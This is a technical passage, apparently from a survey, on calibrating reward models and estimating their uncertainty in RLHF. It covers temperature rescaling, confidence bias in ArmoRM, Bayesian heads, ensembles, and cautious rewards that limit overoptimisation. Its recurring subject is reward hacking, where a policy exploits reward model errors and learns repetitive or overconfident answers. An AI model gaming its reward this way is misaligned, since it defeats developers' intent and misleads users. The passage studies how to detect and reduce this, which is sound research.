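$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{T}\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta T\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

Multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximises it. Training on the divided rewards therefore has the same optimum as training on the original ones with a KL strength of $\beta T$. The best policy can also be written out explicitly:

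$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta T}\right)$$

If the proxy that scored the answer of repeated phrases at 7.1 gave a good answer 5.0, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the repetitive answer against the good one by $e^{21}$, more than a billion. Dividing the rewards by $T = 2$ reduces the factor to $e^{10.5}$, about 36,000. The policy still shifts towards the worse answer, and a larger $T$ reduces that shift only by reducing every real improvement too. A developer who already tries several values of $\beta$ gains nothing from $T$, because varying either one produces the same set of policies.

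(A different $T$ for each prompt would change how far the policy moves on each prompt, but not which answers it moves towards. In algorithms that standardise the rewards for each prompt before using them, even this effect disappears.)

To keep a policy from learning the repetitive answer, the reward model must either rank that answer below the good one or give it a larger uncertainty, which policy training can use to discount its reward. A penalty during the reward model's training can change the ranking by shrinking some features more than others. Bayesian methods and ensembles can supply uncertainty that varies between answers.

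The rescaling argument also applies to policy experiments. A penalised reward model often has smaller margins, so at the same $\beta$ it trains a more cautious policy, which can look like robustness even if the ranking hasn't changed. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranking, so the gains that Wu and colleagues and Yang, Ding and colleagues found with it are good evidence that their penalties improved the ranking.

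### Biases in the preference data

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still have a harmful bias. Suppose raters choose the more confidently worded answer in 80% of pairs, whether or not it is correct. A calibrated model then gives confident wording a margin of $\log 4$, about 1.4. This margin also fits held-out labels, because the same kind of rater produced them. A weight penalty might reduce the margin to 0.5, but best-of-n sampling would still choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers.

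Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, was strongly biased towards answers with high confidence scores. They made two versions of each answer in RewardBench, one with a high score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). ArmoRM preferred the high-score version for 97% of the chosen answers and 87% of the rejected ones, where a low score would have been more fitting. It ranked 92% of the pairs correctly without scores, but only 41% when the rejected answer had the high score and the chosen answer had the low one.

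Leng and colleagues did not trace the bias to particular training pairs. They note that preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so the model may be generalising from raters' liking for assured prose. Whatever the cause, neither the ordinary loss nor a general penalty on weights or margins contains anything that would correct the bias.

Their first remedy changes the training data. They take an existing preference dataset, add both a high and a low score to every answer, and fine-tune the reward model with

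$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c, \text{high}) - r(y_c, \text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_r, \text{low}) - r(y_r, \text{high})\big).$$

This teaches the model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. After this training, one Llama reward model preferred high confidence on 38% of rejected answers, down from 94%, and its accuracy on the original pairs hardly changed. The method treats the chosen answer as correct, although both answers may be wrong. Leng and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only pairs with a large difference in quality.

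Their second remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward calculation during training. It removes the confidence score from the answer, computes the reward $\hat{r}$ of what remains, and uses

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 if it states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. The formula has two weaknesses. It is linear in $s$, so the policy earns most by always stating 0 or 1, whereas a proper scoring rule would reward an honest 70%. It also compares rewards across prompts through $\bar{r}$, and Bradley–Terry training leaves those differences undetermined. Centring the rewards might be useful here.

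Both remedies worked better than these weaknesses suggest. Leng and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested two language models on six datasets with two styles of prompt. The changed reward calculation gave a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons, and the retrained reward model did so in 23. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, the Llama policy's ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.155 with the changed calculation and to 0.191 with the retrained reward model, and accuracy rose slightly in both cases. Refinement did not always improve, and on common-sense questions the same policy's AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.60 and 0.58 respectively.

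The evidence that ordinary PPO causes the overconfidence is weaker than the paper claims. In the same results, PPO lowered ECE in 13 of the 24 comparisons with its starting model, often because accuracy rose. ECE here measures the calibration of the policy's stated confidence in its own answers, not of the reward model's preference probabilities.

### Choosing and checking a penalty

The developer should first find out what is wrong with the unpenalised reward model. They can start by having several raters judge a few hundred held-out pairs, which shows how much of the error comes from disagreement between raters. After fitting a temperature, they can compare the model's confidence with the raters' votes and measure accuracy separately on familiar prompts, new prompts and answers from new language models. Scoring small sets of answers that differ only in length, format or stated confidence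 shows whether these features affect the reward.

The choice of remedy depends on the fault. If the model is too confident on pairs where raters disagree, soft labels address the cause. If accuracy drops on new prompts or new kinds of answer, the text-generation loss has the best evidence. If the ranking changes with the wording, a paraphrase penalty is suitable, though it may reduce accuracy on familiar pairs. If the model prefers the wrong feature, it needs new training pairs in which the better answer has less of that feature. Centring the rewards is easy to try, but the published results conflict.

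The developer can then choose the penalty's strength as for weight decay, with a separate temperature for each candidate. Results on new prompts and new answer sources should count for more than those on familiar pairs, because a policy will produce unfamiliar answers.

Next, the developer should check whether the penalty has changed how the reward model ranks answers or only the scale of its scores. Both reward models score the same 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts. If the same answer gets the top score from both almost every time, the penalty will give little protection in best-of-n sampling. Where the top answers differ, new raters compare the two without knowing which model scored which highest. With 400 such comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 52% would not justify the penalty.

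The final test is to run reinforcement learning briefly with each reward model at several values of $\beta$. The developer collects new labels for the policies' answers and plots the answers' quality against the KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty is worth keeping if it gives better answers at the same divergence. A comparison at a single $\beta$ would not separate this benefit from the effect of smaller rewards.

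## Estimating how uncertain a reward model is

A penalty during training can improve how a reward model ranks answers, but it doesn't show which rewards are based on little data. To find these, a developer needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty for each answer. The estimate can come from a Gaussian over the reward head's weights, disagreement among several heads or adapters, or dropout. Some reward models also predict a variance directly, but this variance doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty.

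### A Bayesian linear head

The cheapest method freezes the language model and treats only the last layer as uncertain. The frozen network turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding $z$, the vector of numbers at the last token, and the reward is $\theta^\top z$. The weights $\theta$ have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and precision $\lambda$. The Laplace approximation then gives the posterior

$$\theta \mid D \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta,\, H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I,$$

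where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The reward of a new answer has mean $\hat\theta^\top z$ and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

The developer computes and inverts $H$ once, after training. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, add the approximation to a trained head of about 512 weights, so their matrix has only 262,000 entries. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that scoring an answer then takes one pass through the network and one matrix-vector product. The product takes almost no computation compared with the pass.

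*RewardUQ* uses a simplified version of this head that leaves out the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$, following earlier work on active learning (choosing which pairs to label next). It omits them because they change whenever $\theta$ does, so keeping them would mean recomputing all of $H$ each time. Each factor is at most 0.25, so leaving them out makes the variance at least four times too small wherever the data dominate the prior. In the ten-pair example at $\lambda = 1$, the variance of the tested weight would be 0.09 instead of 0.42.

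*RewardUQ* also scales $\lambda$ inconsistently. It finds $\hat\theta$ by minimising the mean loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, but builds $H$ from a sum over pairs. With 62,000 training pairs and $\lambda = 0.01$, the centre of the Gaussian therefore corresponds to a prior precision of 620, and its width to a prior precision of 0.01. In a direction that the data don't constrain, the standard deviation is 10, whereas the penalty used to find $\hat\theta$ implies 0.04. This may be why the paper draws the Bayesian head's intervals at only half a standard deviation on each side, which covers 38% of a Gaussian, compared with two standard deviations for the small-head ensemble and dropout.

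### Why a comparison needs its own error bar

The matrix $H$ contains only differences between embeddings, so if two answers to the same prompt always share some feature, no amount of preference data will determine its weight.

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates. The first measures how technical the prompt is, so it is the same for both answers, and the second is 1 if the answer contains a worked example. The data are the same ten unanimous pairs as before, and every difference is $(0, 1)$. At $\lambda = 1$ this gives

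$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.37 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.42 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a technical prompt with a first coordinate of 3, the answer with a worked example has the embedding $(3, 1)$, a reward of 1.63 and a variance of $9 + 0.42 = 9.42$. The answer without one has the embedding $(3, 0)$, a reward of 0 and a variance of 9. Their standard deviations are 3.07 and 3.00, so the error bars mostly overlap, and the model seems to provide no information about which answer is better.

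The margin depends on the difference between the embeddings, and its variance is

$$(z_1 - z_2)^\top H^{-1} (z_1 - z_2) = 0.42.$$

The 9 cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, because both contain the same unknown quantity. The margin is 1.63, with a standard deviation of 0.65. One standard deviation either way gives preference probabilities from 0.73 to 0.91. Combining the top of one reward's error bar with the bottom of the other's gives a range from 0.01 to 0.9995.

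Collecting more data doesn't stop the separate error bars from overlapping. After 1,000 unanimous pairs, the margin is 5.25 with a standard deviation of 0.4, but each separate error bar represents a standard deviation of about 3.

Adding the standard deviations of two rewards never understates the uncertainty of their difference, but it can greatly overstate it. Adding their variances, as if the rewards were independent, can overstate or understate it. For example, if two answers have values of 1 and −1 on an untested feature, each reward has a variance of 1 at $\lambda = 1$. The variances add up to 2, but the variance of the difference is 4.

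*RewardUQ* builds its bounds on preference probabilities from separate error bars on the two responses' rewards. It also counts a prediction as confident only if those error bars don't overlap, so uncertainty about features the responses share can keep a prediction from counting as confident even when that uncertainty can't affect the comparison.

A developer who needs a single measure of uncertainty for each answer can subtract the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt and compute the standard deviation of the difference. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (2026) similarly applies the Gaussian to each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the answers sampled for the same prompt. The shared part cancels, and the calculation gives the probability that the answer is truly above average.

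### Ensembles of heads and adapters

An ensemble replaces the Gaussian with several trained models and uses the spread of their rewards to estimate uncertainty. *RewardUQ* tests two kinds. The first consists of 20 small heads, each with two layers of 128 units, trained on the same frozen embedding. The second consists of eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head, so each member can also change the embedding.

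The small heads need little compute because the language model runs only once per answer. But their rewards can differ only in how they use the features in the frozen embedding. Adapters can in principle learn different features, but they require eight passes through the network. With so few members, the estimated spread is uncertain. If the members' rewards follow a Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 27% with eight members and 16% with 20.

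Reward heads that share features can give the same answer different rewards but still give the same margin between two answers. Suppose three heads give one answer rewards of 1, 4 and 7 and another answer rewards of 0, 3 and 6. The rewards for each answer have a standard deviation of 3, but the margin is 1 in every head because the heads differ only in their arbitrary zero points. *RewardUQ* reduces this spread with a centring penalty, which it describes as crucial. Computing each head's margin first, then the spread of those margins, removes the problem without a penalty.

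To keep members different, *RewardUQ* adds an anchoring penalty that holds each member near its own random start. For member $k$ with $d$ weights, the penalty is

$$\frac{a}{d}\,\big\|\theta_k - \theta_k^{(0)}\big\|^2,$$

where $\theta_k^{(0)}$ are the starting weights and $a$ is the strength. As in the ten-pair example, an ordinary weight penalty would erase the disagreement in directions without data.

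For the spread to match a Bayesian posterior, the starting weights must come from the prior that the penalty implies, but in *RewardUQ* they don't. With $a = 1$, 62,000 pairs and a head of about 540,000 weights on a 4,096-number embedding, the penalty implies a prior standard deviation of about 2. The initialisation scheme gives the first layer's weights a standard deviation of about 0.02. In untested directions each member keeps its starting values, so the spread there reflects the initialisation and is about 100 times narrower than the penalty's prior.

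A weight that never receives a gradient stays at its initial value even without a penalty. Anchoring therefore mainly improves on ordinary weight decay, which *RewardUQ* sets to zero in every run. This may explain why its search selected an anchoring strength of zero for two of the ten starting models.

### Dropout

The dropout method in *RewardUQ* has no reward head. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on preference pairs and takes as the reward a constant times

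$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

the log of how much more probable the answer has become than under the starting model. A term that depends only on the prompt completes the reward and cancels in comparisons. Dropout acts just before the layer that predicts the next token, and 20 random masks give 20 rewards. Only that last layer has to run 20 times, though scoring also requires a pass through the starting model. As with dropout in general, the spread depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weights more than on the amount of data.

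### Heads that predict a variance

Another design gives the reward model a second output for the variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assumes that the value of an answer to a rater is Gaussian, with mean $r(x,y)$ and standard deviation $\nu(x,y)$, and the network predicts both. The probability that a rater prefers the first answer is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{\nu^2(x,y_1) + \nu^2(x,y_2)}}\right),$$

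where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A large $\nu$ pulls the probability towards 50%, so the model can have a large difference in average reward and still predict that raters will disagree.

This variance measures how much raters disagree. A million more votes on the funny and the sincere toast would not change $\nu$. For an answer unlike anything in the training data, the model extrapolates $\nu$ as it does its other outputs, and nothing in the loss makes it grow. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty in language models, make the same distinction between variance-predicting heads, which capture aleatoric uncertainty, and Bayesian reward models, which capture epistemic uncertainty.

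Comparisons also determine $\nu$ only loosely. A margin of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a 60% preference, and so does a margin of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4, so a single pair can't distinguish the two. Doubling every $r$ and every $\nu$ doesn't change any of the predictions.

A reward model can represent both kinds of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a random representation of each answer for ambiguity in the labels and random last-layer weights for the model's epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* instead assumes every answer has one fixed reward and puts all the randomness in the Bradley–Terry formula, so any spread in its rewards is epistemic.

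| Method | Source of the spread | Cost of scoring an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Prior and curvature of the loss | One pass and a matrix product |
| 20 small heads | Random starts | One pass and 20 small heads |
| 8 LoRA adapters | Random starts | 8 passes |
| Dropout with DPO | Random masks | One pass through each of two models, last layer 20 times |
| Variance-predicting head | Disagreement among raters | One pass |

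### How well disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving (2022) got a discouraging result from an early test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. All members started from the same pretrained language model, but each had a new random last layer and its own random half of the data. The averaged predictions were nonetheless well calibrated.

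They first used the disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. The algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random, kept the one on which the members disagreed most, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving needed the true preference probabilities. They trained one reward model on all the human labels, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of this artificial data and measured each prediction's error as its distance from the truth. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and this error (1 if both put the pairs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated) was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. They conclude that disagreement explains at most 13% of the variance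 in error, and suspect that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too alike.

The correlation is hard to interpret because even perfect uncertainty estimates can't predict the size of each error. An estimate gives the width of the distribution an error comes from, and even a wide distribution produces some small errors. If errors are Gaussian and the true standard deviation of most pairs lies within a factor of 1.4 of the typical one, perfect estimates would give a rank correlation of only about 0.36, rising to about 0.7 if most lie within a factor of 3. The measured value therefore indicates poor estimates only if the true uncertainty varied widely between pairs. The failure to choose useful comparisons also suggests that the estimates were poor, though Gleave and Irving note that random choice may be hard to beat on such a narrow task.

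They also suggest that thousands of members might be enough, which seems unlikely. With 42 members, the estimated standard deviation is already within about 11% of what an infinite ensemble would give, and adding members can't create differences that the training procedure doesn't produce.

The experiments used models of at most 1.3 billion parameters and a single task, so the numbers may not carry over to current reward models. Still, the two results together show that a reward model can have well-calibrated probabilities and an uninformative estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, so a low ECE is not evidence that that estimate is good.

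### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ*, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in February 2026, is the broadest comparison of these methods so far. It covers the Bayesian linear head, the small heads, the LoRA adapters and dropout. The starting models are Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout take more compute to train, so the comparison includes them only for models with up to 4 billion parameters.

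The researchers tuned the settings on UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs, and tested on RewardBench. They repeated the training on two other datasets, with 77,000 and 273,000 pairs.

Each prediction is right or wrong, and it is confident if the two reward intervals don't overlap. The confident true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A ranking score combines them. For accuracy $A$, confident true rate $C_T$ and confident false rate $C_F$, it is

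$$\frac{C_T}{A + 0.2\,(1-A)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-A) + 0.2\,A}.$$

The constant 0.2 sets the balance between rewarding accuracy and rewarding well-placed confidence.

This score can favour a model that reports no uncertainty. Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and is confident on 400 of those 800 and on 40 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its intervals are informative, because its confident predictions are right 91% of the time, compared with 80% for all its predictions. It scores 0.365. Shrinking every interval to zero width makes all 1,000 predictions confident and raises the score to 0.397.

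A second measure, the expected bound calibration error (EBCE), guards against this by averaging how far the upper bounds on preference probabilities fall below the observed frequencies. By symmetry, it also measures how far the lower bounds sit above those frequencies. Overly wide intervals never increase the EBCE, so a model that gave bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would get a perfect EBCE of 0. The ranking score would give this model 0 because it is never confident, so the two measures have to be read together.

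The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. Methods with a frozen embedding did much better on Skywork models than on plain Qwen3 models, where adapters and dropout beat them. This fits the low accuracy that Yang, Ding and colleagues found with a frozen network. Most earlier studies started from general models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that they could have done better with a model already tuned for preferences.

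Starting from a Skywork model helps partly because those models had already learned from about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains. The new head's error bars don't account for this earlier training, because a Bayesian head fitted to 62,000 pairs computes its variance from those pairs alone.

Larger models were more accurate but brought diminishing returns. Their confident errors fell more slowly than their confident correct predictions rose, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

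All four methods looked similarly calibrated on RewardBench, with ECE typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. One exception was the small-head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose EBCE rose sharply. The methods looked similar partly because the researchers chose settings under a ceiling of 0.05 on ECE and 0.01 on EBCE, which usually excluded badly calibrated versions of any method before the test. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the methods would be equally well calibrated if tuned in other ways.

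The researchers did not train a policy against any of these reward models because they wanted to judge the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. Their results therefore don't show whether a higher ranking score makes a reward model harder to exploit.

### A reward model whose confidence stays below 1

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the uncertainty on the preference probability itself. Their reward model first reads $N$ example preferences, which tell it what standard to apply, and then judges a new pair. For each answer it outputs a utility $u$ and an evidence score $e$. Together these define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, for the probability $p$ that the first answer is preferred. Its mean and concentration are

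$$\mu = \sigma(u_1 - u_2), \qquad \tau = \log(1+e^{e_1}) + \log(1+e^{e_2}) + 1.$$

The mean is the usual Bradley–Terry probability. A larger $\tau$ makes the distribution narrower.

Write $Q$ for this distribution and $P_0$ for a uniform prior over $p$. The loss on a pair where the rater chose the first answer is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p] + \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_0),$$

where $\omega$ is a constant divided by $N$. The KL term here compares two distributions over a preference probability and has nothing to do with the KL penalty on a policy. Combining the two terms gives $\omega$ times the divergence from $Q$ to a distribution proportional to $P_0(p)\,p^{1/\omega}$, plus a constant. The loss is therefore lowest when $Q$ equals that distribution, which is a Beta distribution with

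$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + 1/\omega}{2 + 1/\omega}, \qquad \tau^* = 2 + \frac{1}{\omega}.$$

With a KL weight of 0.1 and one example preference, $\mu^*$ is 11/12, or about 0.92. This weight has the same effect as counting the label ten times, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the same number after ten wins out of ten. With 16 examples, $\mu^*$ is 0.994.

The theorem guarantees that pushing the probability all the way to 1 cannot lower the loss on any single training pair. For several reasons, it does not guarantee that reward overoptimisation will be prevented, although Hong, Tang and Wang claim that it does.

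The optimum depends only on the prior, the KL weight and $N$, so it is the same for a pair on which 51% of raters agree as for one on which 99% do. Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 1/12$ has the same optimum of 0.92. The best concentration is also the same for every pair, so the loss doesn't train the model to output less evidence for an unfamiliar answer. The proof treats $\mu$ and $\tau$ as free numbers for each pair, but a real network computes them from shared weights. On a new answer, where no loss applies, the margin can exceed the training optimum by any amount. Capping confidence also doesn't correct the wrong rankings that a policy exploits.

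The experiments do show that the KL term helps the model follow the example preferences. Hong, Tang and Wang reversed a share of the examples, from none to all in steps of 10%, and measured the share of new pairs that the model ranked by the reversed standard. Their "ECE" is the average gap between the two shares. For 32 examples, it was 0.25 without the KL term and 0.10 with it.

This measure differs from calibration in the usual sense, and a perfectly calibrated model would do worse on it. If 30% of the examples are reversed, such a model gives the original preference a probability of 70% on every new pair. It therefore always ranks the original choice first and follows the reversed standard on 0% of pairs, a gap of 0.30 from the share of reversed examples. Its average gap over all 11 shares would be 0.18.

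For reinforcement learning, the paper multiplies each answer's utility by its evidence term and describes the resulting score as heuristic. Shifting the arbitrary zero point of the utilities changes these products by different amounts, so it can change which answer ranks first. On mathematics problems, the policy trained on this score reached 53.8%, compared with 51.4% with a Bradley–Terry reward model. A stronger KL weight gave 50.2%. With 500 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

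### Testing an uncertainty estimate

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* requires that any of these variances track true epistemic uncertainty before it is used. A developer can check this on held-out pairs without knowing the true preference probabilities. The margin alone predicts which pairs the model will get wrong, so the check is whether adding the standard deviation improves that prediction.

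Let $m$ be the margin of a pair and $s$ the estimated standard deviation of that margin. The developer fits two numbers, $T > 0$ and $c \ge 0$, by minimising the NLL of

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{T\sqrt{1 + c\,s^2}}\right).$$

With $c = 0$ this is ordinary temperature scaling. A positive $c$ lowers confidence further on pairs with a large $s$. The fit also corrects the overall size of the error bars, which the prior precision or the initialisation may have set arbitrarily. The developer then compares the NLL on separate test pairs with that of temperature scaling alone. If the NLL is no lower, the standard deviation adds nothing useful on that kind of data.

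The pairs must include unfamiliar answers, because $s$ may hardly vary on pairs like the training data, in which case even a good estimate would fail the test. The developer should test answers from a trained policy separately, since an estimate that works for new prompts may still fail on the answers that a policy finds by searching for high rewards.

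## Training a policy against an uncertain reward

A developer who has an uncertainty estimate for each answer can subtract part of it from the reward before training the policy. This penalises an answer with a high but uncertain score more than one with a lower but better-supported score. The penalty has reduced reward overoptimisation in experiments with gold reward models, but it can't correct errors that aren't reflected in the uncertainty estimate.

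### Why optimisation finds overestimates

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error. The two are independent and Gaussian, and both average zero over all answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected quality of an answer with score $s$, which here becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

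If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The errors average zero over all answers but not over the answers that a search picks, because a positive error makes an answer more likely to be picked.

Under these assumptions, a harder search still raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, so they conclude that real errors must break the assumptions in some way. Errors that vary more for some answers than for others would be enough to cause a fall. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for 99% of answers and 3 for the other 1%, which are unlike the training data. The table gives the approximate average quality of the answer that best-of-n picks under three ways of scoring.

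| Number of answers | Score as it stands | Score minus half the error variance | Score shrunk by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

With the plain score, the quality of the selected answer rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. Among 1,000 answers, about ten are unfamiliar, and the best-scoring of those ten usually beats all 990 familiar ones because of the error in its score. Subtracting half the error variance takes 4.5 points from every unfamiliar answer and almost nothing from the others, which prevents most of the drop in quality. At 10,000 answers, a few errors are large enough to outweigh this penalty.

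Shrinking the scores works best because it turns each score into the expected quality given the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the general fact behind this in a proof: if a reward model's scores are correct posterior means, a policy's expected true reward equals its expected score, however strongly the policy is optimised. Overoptimisation therefore implies that some of the scores are not correct posterior means. An uncertainty penalty is a rough correction for scores that training has not shrunk enough.

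### Deriving the cautious reward

How much to subtract has mostly been a matter of trial and error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper from June 2026, derives an amount by imagining an adversary. The reward model gives a distribution $p$ for the reward of one answer. The adversary may replace it with a worse distribution $Q$, but has to pay for the change in proportion to the KL divergence between them. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

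$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\}$$

Suppose $p$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (here $\sigma$ is a standard deviation and not the sigmoid function). If the adversary moves the mean down by $\delta$ and leaves the variance alone, the KL divergence is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and the total is

$$\mu - \delta + \frac{\beta\,\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

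This is lowest at $\delta = \sigma^2/\beta$, where it equals

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Considering only shifts of the mean loses nothing. The adversary's best distribution in general is proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, and for a Gaussian this is the same Gaussian moved down by $\sigma^2/\beta$. For any other distribution the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

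With an ensemble, the expectation is an average over the members. As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for deviating outweighs any gain to the adversary, and $\tilde r$ approaches the ensemble's mean. The penalty vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero, so $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest member's score. For example, if eight of ten members score an answer at 4 and the other two score it at 0, the mean is 3.2, and $\tilde r$ is 3.06 at $\beta = 10$, 1.54 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.16 at $\beta = 0.1$.

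The Gaussian formula also has the mean as a limit, but not the minimum. For the same ten scores it gives 3.07, 1.92 and −9.6, the last of which is far below every member's score. The paper still recommends the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because a few members aren't enough to determine the finer shape of a distribution. With five members, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%. A developer who uses the Gaussian version with a small $\beta$ could use the lowest member's score as a lower bound on the result.

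The paper presents the coefficient $1/(2\beta)$ as a principled default that needs no tuning. This depends on using the same $\beta$ for the adversary's cost and the policy's KL penalty, which the paper describes as a simplification. The policy's $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, while the adversary's reflects how much the developer distrusts the uncertainty estimate. Using one value for both also leads to very large penalties, since a $\beta$ of 0.01 gives a coefficient of 50.

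The mathematics also does not show that caution is right, because the result depends on the starting assumption. If the developer instead averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over the possible rewards, the same paper derives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which rewards uncertainty. Maximising the plain expected reward gives $\mu$, which ignores uncertainty. The minus sign in the cautious objective comes from assuming an adversary. Whether that assumption helps a real policy is an empirical question, and the paper reports no experiments.

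### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose answer A has a mean reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and answer B a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. At $\beta = 1$ the cautious rewards are

$$\text{A: } 2 - \frac{0.09}{2} = 1.96, \qquad \text{B: } 3 - \frac{2.25}{2} = 1.88,$$

so A wins. At $\beta = 2$ they are 1.98 and 2.44, and B wins. The order changes at $\beta = 1.08$.

Best-of-n would follow this order strictly, but a policy under a KL penalty only shifts its probabilities. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the uncertainty term raises A's share of their combined probability under the best policy from 27% to 52%, which makes the policy nearly indifferent between the two.

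A third answer, C, is bad, but every member of the ensemble scores it near 4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its cautious reward at $\beta = 1$ is 3.995. Taking the minimum over the members doesn't help, because the lowest score is still far above 3. C also beats A and B at any penalty strength $\beta$, because it has both the highest mean and the smallest variance.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes that the expected size of the reward's error is below some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. C violates this assumption. In experiments on grid worlds and simulated robots with synthetic annotators, discounting uncertain rewards cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. These settings are far simpler than language, and the results don't show that the assumption holds for a reward model that scores text.

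### How researchers measure overoptimisation

Nearly all the experiments on language models follow the design of Gao and colleagues. They labelled 100,000 pairs with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, held out a tenth of the pairs, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policies had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

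$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d),$$

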